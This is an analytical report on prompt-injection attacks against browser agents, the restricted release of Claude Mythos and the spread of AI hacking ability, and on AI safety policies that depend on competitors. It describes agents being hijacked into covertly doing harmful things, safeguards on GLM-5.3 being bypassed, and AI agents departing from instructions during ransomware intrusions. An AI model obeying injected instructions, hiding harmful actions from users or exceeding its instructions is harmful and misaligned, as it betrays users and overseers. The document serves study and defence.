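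Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Fortune that tests by AI attackers can catch obvious failures but do not change the underlying problem. He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Limits on what an agent may do can work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. For example, an agent that is not logged in to the user's bank cannot move money out of it.

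### The 2026 results

By 2026 Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in the company's original test, even without extra safeguards. The company replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, without extra safeguards, 17.6% of the new attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for the newer Opus 5.

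The new test also shows that failure rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, Opus 4.5 failed 16.7% of the time, compared with the 1.4% published that November. The two tests used somewhat different settings, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the safeguards clearly worked much less well against attacks that Anthropic had not prepared for.

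Anthropic has since added detectors that scan web content for attacks as Claude reads it, and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. With these safeguards in place, no attack in the new test succeeded against Opus 5 or two other recent models, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

Results from outside Anthropic are less favorable. In a general prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. By comparison, Anthropic reports that known attack techniques succeed less than 0.08% of the time against its browser product running Opus 4.8 with all safeguards on.

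Tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give a further reason for caution. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test the system that automatically approves the agent's actions, and none of the attacks succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack that Rehberger then designed specifically for that system, which succeeded about 60–80% of the time in a small sample. Claude Code does different work from a browser agent, but Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism to approve actions.

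Reports of very high attack rates can also mislead. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) points out that the highest published figures, some above 80%, tend to come from older models or from the weakest model in a study. In the paper's own tests, reproductions of several well-known attacks failed against the newest models in all 40 trials. The paper also cites Anthropic's own browser test, in which the attack rate counted by scenario fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

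The newest agents resist known attacks far better than those of 2024, but a skilled person who studies one system can still sometimes defeat it. For most users, that improvement probably matters more than the remaining weakness, because few attackers will design a new attack for one ordinary person. It is less reassuring for a company whose secrets are worth weeks of an attacker's time.

### How suppliers compare

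The best public comparison of suppliers is *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hid this from the user. Attempts succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

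The competition tested models without all the safeguards of finished products. Only 8 of its 41 scenarios involved operating a computer through its screen, and the rest covered programming and other tools. Participants could also see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually cannot. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often people suffer them.

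Some attack strategies worked across several companies' models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one agent and use it against users of another. Withholding one product does little to stop this, particularly as anyone can run open-source agents such as Browser Use and OpenClaw and decide which safeguards to keep.

A browser agent's safety depends both on how well its model resists hidden instructions and on what the agent is allowed to access. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's content. Without it, a malicious page in one tab could read a bank account open in another.

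In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven browser agents handled this rule in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They made Atlas pass information from one site to another, and found conditions that would allow similar attacks in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Google's Chrome with Gemini. The agents in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox had fewer powers and stronger security. They particularly cautioned against Claude for Chrome because extensions can do so much to a page. Anthropic's agent was therefore among the most dangerous if hijacked, even though it ran on the model that was hardest to hijack in the Gray Swan competition.

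Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington, where both researchers work, that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". Roesner blamed competitive pressure for the agents' release. Microsoft, whose browser did well in the comparison, partly funded the study, but others can fairly easily check the differences in permissions that the researchers describe.

Other researchers kept finding flaws that several suppliers' products shared. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested, including Atlas and Comet, to reveal sensitive data. Most of the suppliers had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026) reported it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*. In September *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a weakness that affected agents in Chrome, Edge,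 Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers. They show that attacks are possible, but not how much money or private information users have lost to real ones.

### Did the precautions spread?

Confirmation steps became common among the leading suppliers. Operator had them in January 2025, Claude for Chrome in August and Atlas in October. But Anthropic had recommended human oversight before Operator existed, so the idea did not come from OpenAI's delay. Confirmation is an obvious precaution, and each company might have adopted it independently.

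Other precautions differed between products. Atlas offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and OpenAI recommends it for tasks that do not require a login. Anthropic's pilot blocked whole categories of website. The University of Washington's results show that by early 2026 suppliers had not agreed on what an agent may read.

Anthropic has since made confirmations less frequent. By default, Claude in Chrome now approves actions it judges safe, although users can go back to approving each one themselves. A reasonable argument for this change is that few people will watch an agent closely for a whole task or read every request before clicking "yes". Tangermann describes an early Atlas agent that took 16 minutes to find flights. An automatic check doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it can fail in the same way for every user at once, and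 nobody may notice.

The change can also make other flaws worse. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that any other extension in the user's browser could hijack Claude for Chrome and make it read the user's email and documents. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*).

Joint testing has spread more clearly than any single safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the Gray Swan competition. Its organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes the full data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with Google DeepMind among the partners. Reflection, which developed Beam, is also sponsoring a public contest with other AI companies to find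 flaws in finished agents. Joint testing did not require any company to withhold a product, and it helps a company's competitors as much as the company itself.

Developers have cooperated less consistently after researchers find a flaw. The security company Trail of Bits did not name the products it found problems in, because the suppliers declined to coordinate the disclosure (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner got thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by the time they published.

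Unlike a supplier, an employer can ban every AI browser from its computers, including open-source ones if staff cannot install their own software. Employees then cannot switch from a careful supplier to a careless one at work. Anthropic also lets administrators take the milder step of limiting Claude to approved websites. Either measure probably prevents more accidents involving a company's own data than one supplier's decision to wait, but neither protects the personal email and bank accounts that employees use at home.

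### Why fewer users means fewer accidents

When OpenAI was holding back Operator in late 2024, Anthropic's agent was already available, but it required users to set up special software on their own hardware. Hardly any ordinary ChatGPT customer would have done that to save a few minutes of shopping. Unlike fraudsters, who would switch to a competitor's product, nearly all of those who would have tried Operator presumably went without an agent for a while, so OpenAI's delay reduced their exposure to prompt injection.

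Limiting a release can prevent many attacks even if some users switch to a rival. Suppose a million people would use a new agent, each person's agent meets one hidden instruction a month, and 11.2% of these attacks succeed. Over three months, a full release leads to 336,000 successful attacks. If the company instead admits only 1,000 people, its agent accounts for 336. If a tenth of the others use a rival agent that fails twice as often, they experience about 67,000 more, so the total still falls by four fifths. The number of attacks is invented, and the 11.2% comes from a test designed to fool the agent, so the true totals would be much smaller, but the proportional reduction would be the same.

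Having fewer users may also mean fewer attacks. Planting instructions on websites is worthwhile only if enough agents read them, and a popular agent with access to email and bank accounts increases the incentive. A supplier with hundreds of millions of customers can put an agent into wide use almost immediately, while a specialist tool would take much longer to reach as many people.

This argument for waiting gets weaker as browser agents become common. Once Google and Microsoft offer them in browsers that people already have, someone who cannot get one supplier's agent can easily switch to another. The differences in resistance between suppliers then start to favour release. If browser agents had the attack success rates measured in the Gray Swan competition, withholding the most resistant model would increase accidents if more than about 6% of its users moved to the least resistant one.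 Limits on what an agent can access could easily raise or lower that figure.

Anthropic's original argument for early release also has some support. The company now trains Claude on attacks found by monitoring real use as well as attacks from its own tests, and OpenAI similarly uses attacks it observes against its users. A company that releases nothing cannot learn from such attacks, but it does not need millions of users to start. Claude for Chrome's safeguards improved most visibly while it was open only to a small group.

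In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Atlas on 9 August as it cut back on side projects (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). It moved the browser agent into ChatGPT's desktop app, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) adds that some features would go into a Chrome extension. Because people no longer have to install a new browser to use the agent, the move probably exposes more of them to prompt injection than Atlas did, so OpenAI's default settings now matter more.

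## Claude Mythos Preview and the spread of hacking ability in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from nearly all customers, even as it was opening its browser agent to more of them. It said it did not plan to make Mythos generally available. This time the worry was misuse, because in a few weeks of testing the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

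To use such a flaw, an attacker must be able to find it, which is called discovery, and build something that takes advantage of it, which is called exploitation. The attacker might then crash the program or steal data. The software's maker can remove the flaw with a patch, a corrected version of the code, but a patch protects users only once they have installed it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, including some that might not be careful. It thought the consequences for economies, public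 safety and national security could be severe.

Defenders could use the same ability to repair software before attackers exploited it, so Anthropic gave them the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside partners at launch included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

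Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. It wanted to sell models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. In late April the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. After that, the restriction was no longer entirely Anthropic's own decision, although no law required it.

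### OpenAI catches up within weeks

Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of isolated tasks. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos, but a difference of one success means very little with so few attempts.

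However, the version of Mythos that AISI had tested was an early one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, or saved state, of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

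According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing's partners received the newer checkpoint on 7 April. The comparison in which GPT-5.5 appeared to match Mythos therefore used a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, the April version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, so the two models were four or five months of ordinary progress apart. These estimates are rough, with 90% confidence intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

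OpenAI had also put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. It gave versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted security workers, through a programme called Trusted Access. A high score in a government test therefore does not show that a criminal with an ordinary subscription could have got the same help.

By 23 June OpenAI had a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that outperformed Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5, on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic's head start over its strongest competitor thus lasted between three and eleven weeks, depending on which version of Mythos one thinks OpenAI had to match. Even eleven weeks is far below the six-month minimum Anthropic had given.

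### Open-weight models take longer

A second closed model of this kind adds less misuse risk than an open-weight one, because its developer can monitor and ban customers. The time before anyone could download a comparable model was the more important head start.

In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on long simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The American government's counterpart to AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6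 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Neither lag estimate was based on Mythos, and AISI warned that its figure might not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat that spring's large jump. If the same lag did apply, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a test attack, while the most capable American models, tested with their safeguards off, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of exploitation, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

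The gap may be partly a result of other companies' safeguards. Developers often train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this is right, safeguards on a released product slow competitors as well as people who would misuse it. This is only a suggestion, though, and developers can also teach the skill directly, as Z.ai did with its next model, GLM-5.3, by letting it practise on security tasks in controlled environments.

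Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. In late September, Anthropic said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, can build complete attacks by itself. In the paper's tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

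Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3's skill lower. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor. But an index averages many tests, so a model can score below Mythos overall and still be able to do what worried Anthropic most.

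The evidence is stronger for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulations with stronger defences. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the withheld capability was almost certainly available to download by November.

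| Follower | When it was available | Time since 7 April | Comparison with Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with safeguards | By 30 April | 23 days at most | Level with an early version, weaker than the partners' version |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | Due in late July | Under 4 months | Well below the leading American models |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | Late August | Nearly 5 months | Comparable according to Anthropic, probably weaker on Epoch AI's index |
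| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | November | About 7 months | Level with Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor |

The best closed models had also improved by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore still had better tools than anyone who relied on downloadable models, but much of the software they were protecting was the same as in April.

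### Finding flaws outpaces fixing them

The benefit of the head start depends on what defenders were able to fix. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, most of them within a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

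Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 projects that much of the internet depends on, and on 22 May it gave these figures for serious flaws.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

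Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed ones still to report. The reported flaws include some that nobody had confirmed, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports.

Some of this was due to timing. Software companies usually allow 90 days between the discovery of a flaw and its publication, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also thought it had missed some repairs, since maintainers do not always announce them. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

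A model can search thousands of files in parallel, but every later step took human time. For each flaw, someone had to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it was, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. The maintainers then had to design a repair that did not break anything else. Repairing a serious flaw took them two weeks on average. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

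Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own because they do not need to find a volunteer or negotiate a publication date. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sold to businesses, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that more paid maintainers would have helped open-source projects more than a longer head start. Anthropic donated $4 million, far less than the $100 million it offered in free use of Mythos, which was generating the reports but could also help partners with repairs.

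In late September, Fasano and colleagues still described Glasswing's achievement as more than 10,000 flaws found, but the benefit to the public depends on how many of those flaws the makers have since repaired and how many users have installed the repairs. If most of the 530 reports followed the two-week average, maintainers had fixed those flaws well before GLM-5.3's weights came out. That estimate doesn't cover the thousands of flaws that were still waiting for someone to check them in May.

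When a program's code is open, a published security fix shows attackers where the weakness was, and they may be able to exploit it until the update reaches users. Doing so used to take considerable skill. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do it for about $1,000 of computing per attack, on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The team had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome failed.

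Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since their attacks took less than two days. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. Such changes to release practices may prove more valuable than any particular batch of patches, because they also protect against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Access for vetted users

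Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after announcing the preview. In October it replaced Glasswing, which was limited to a few dozen organisations it had picked in April, with a broader three-tier system of vetted access. Any qualifying security team can apply for the tier it needs, and approved teams can use Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with weaker filters on security work. Glasswing's members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

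OpenAI ran a similar system. Its Trusted Access programme already covered GPT-5.4, the model before GPT-5.5, so OpenAI may not have taken the idea from Anthropic. By early May, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and American allies sign up, while Anthropic still limited Mythos to about 40 organisations. A town council's security staff would probably have found OpenAI's programme more useful that spring.

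Two Chinese developers also adopted limits, though weaker ones. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and verified users, and withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026; KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*). It then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Judging by Anthropic's figures, maintainers also need about two weeks to patch a single serious flaw.

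Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it by removing security-related data from its training. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without this precaution. Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). This promise limits marginal risk relative to competitors' best models, so it permits more capable releases whenever those models improve. It also compares an open-weight model with closed ones that have safeguards. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations without breaking the promise.

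Even so, Moonshot, a developer of open-weight models, accepted a worse score on a prominent ability because of the risks of that ability. It may have been responding to Anthropic's example, to the alarm that October or to its own government. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws. The proposal was still open for comment, and its effect on open-weight models would depend heavily on whether publishing weights counts as exporting them.

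Anthropic did not visibly lose its market position by withholding Mythos Preview. It kept selling its Opus models throughout, and Glasswing's partners were to pay for Mythos once their free credits ran out. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the best closed model of June 2026, and in August KrASIA was still measuring Z.ai's progress against Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic might still have earned more by selling Mythos to everyone in April, though the publicity about a model too dangerous to release might equally have helped it win customers.

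Restricting access to Mythos more clearly hurt defenders outside the programme. Thousands of hospitals, small software firms and independent researchers could not use it in April, and their systems are often old and badly maintained. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect software that receives little attention. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. A small charity could afford the cheaper models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) observed when GLM-5.2 came out that criminals could too.

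### Could cheaper models already do the work?

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* interpreted the April comparison with GPT-5.5 as a sign that Mythos reflected broader progress more than a singular leap. The newer checkpoint weakens that interpretation. And if several companies were approaching the same ability, Anthropic's head start would be shorter, but the ability would be just as dangerous.

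A more serious objection is that Mythos may be no better than other tools at discovering flaws. Aisle, a start-up with its own AI security tools to promote, claims that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

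Money may also explain some of Glasswing's results. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered these and other organisations up to $100 million of free computing to look for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in discovery was less clear and lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That seems right. The ability to build working attacks is most useful to criminals, so Anthropic had a good reason to withhold it. The same ability also lets the model check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves time for the experts and maintainers who had become the bottleneck. But defenders could have started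 much of the searching earlier with models already on sale. According to Anthropic, Glasswing's announcement persuaded many organisations outside the programme to start searching with those models, and this may have been one of its more useful effects.

### Black October

In October 2026, companies and governments faced an unusual number of serious software flaws at once. One was a decade-old weakness in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and another was in GitLab, where programmers store code. Some security experts called the month "Black October". *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the wave both to AI systems that find flaws and to hackers who use AI to exploit them.

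Kedrosky (2026), in *The Hackening Has Begun*, calculated on 24 October that about half of all the critical flaws ever reported had been disclosed in 2026, including 5.2% in October. Half in just under ten months is an average of about 5% a month, so the year looks more exceptional than October, which was only somewhat busier than the rest of 2026.

The rising count measures disclosures, not attacks. Many of these flaws were found because defenders were looking for them, and publication usually leads to a repair, so the increase is partly what Glasswing set out to achieve. It also means more urgent updates for everyone who runs the software, and more chances for attackers to exploit flaws in organisations that are slow to install them.

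There is less evidence of actual harm, but there is some. Criminals who extort money by locking up or stealing data used AI to break into systems and take files, with a person approving the steps. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations (The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026)). Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes that month's wave of incidents as a sign that AI has given attackers an edge. In some of the incidents, AI agents departed from their instructions, which is an accident risk that vetting customers does little to reduce. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but thieves were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help them.

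The October wave came about two months after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, which fits Anthropic's warning. But closed models had improved greatly since April and defenders were searching harder than ever, which could also explain it. Because a flaw's disclosure rarely reveals which model found it, nobody can yet say how much of the wave came from open-weight models, let alone how much of it Anthropic had postponed.

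Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open-weight models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated existing trends and caused more incidents, but not a collapse. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. After Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he admitted to being nervous about it and allowed that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software.

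So far events support Lambert over those who predicted outright disaster. Emergency teams were strained, but public infrastructure kept working. This is weaker evidence about what would have happened if criminals had had Mythos in April, when they could have attacked software that had not yet been repaired. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, Glasswing's partners had been repairing their software for nearly five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. The calm in September could therefore mean either that the danger was always small or that the head start had reduced it.

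An essay in Lawfare concludes from the speed of the spread that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and private systems, to prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. Desktop computers don't yet have nearly enough memory to run K3.1 Pro, which has around three trillion parameters, but a criminal group can now run it on rented servers without Anthropic's approval.

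## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Written safety policies are the best evidence that one AI company's restraint can spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London. The company promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with a framework by October 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab.

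*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses "capability threshold" to mean the point at which a model needs new safeguards, such as when it can help someone make a biological weapon. But at least six of the thirteen organisations wrote, more or less openly, that their precautions could depend on what competitors do.

### Imitation or government pressure?

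A year after the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it had aimed to offer an example that other companies could draw on. It later claimed that the policy had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how he thinks such a "Race to the Top" works. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it, and outsiders can hardly check why a rival became more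 interested.

The dates are at least as strong evidence of government influence as of Anthropic's. OpenAI described its coming Preparedness Framework on 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy, in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* records that the update reported on voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July, before Anthropic's policy came out. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its first framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the Paris summit.

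It seems that Anthropic provided an example of a safety framework and governments set the deadline for other companies to publish their own. Governments could ask for frameworks partly because Anthropic had shown what one looked like. But three of the largest companies in the industry published theirs 17 months after Anthropic did, and only when the date they had promised arrived.

Legislators then made part of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework each year explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, according to AESOP Academy (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how to comply with its AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet the Californian and European requirements, and kept its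 Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go further. GovAI regards the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules.

None of the product cases led so directly to a common rule. But a framework is much easier to copy than a decision to withhold a product, and SB 53 mainly requires companies to have and publish a policy, without specifying how strong their safeguards must be. TensorFeed points out that the law's $500 million revenue threshold also leaves out smaller developers of open-weight models.

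### Anthropic reverses its default

Anthropic's first safety policy mentioned competitors only when describing an extreme emergency. The company might loosen its restrictions if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover rivals that were not bad actors. It might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This wording stayed in the policy until February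 2026.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the whole approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

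The policy now separates measures into two sets. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do, including keeping at least its current protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. The second set describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unilaterally. Instead, it makes three promises in an appendix that depend on what competitors do.

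- **Anthropic is far ahead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
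- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's old policy was strict unless a rival was careless, but the new one commits it to delay only if all its serious rivals are careful or far behind. Neither condition is met in the most likely situation, where a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weaker or unknown. OpenAI needed at most eleven weeks to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence of a long lead.

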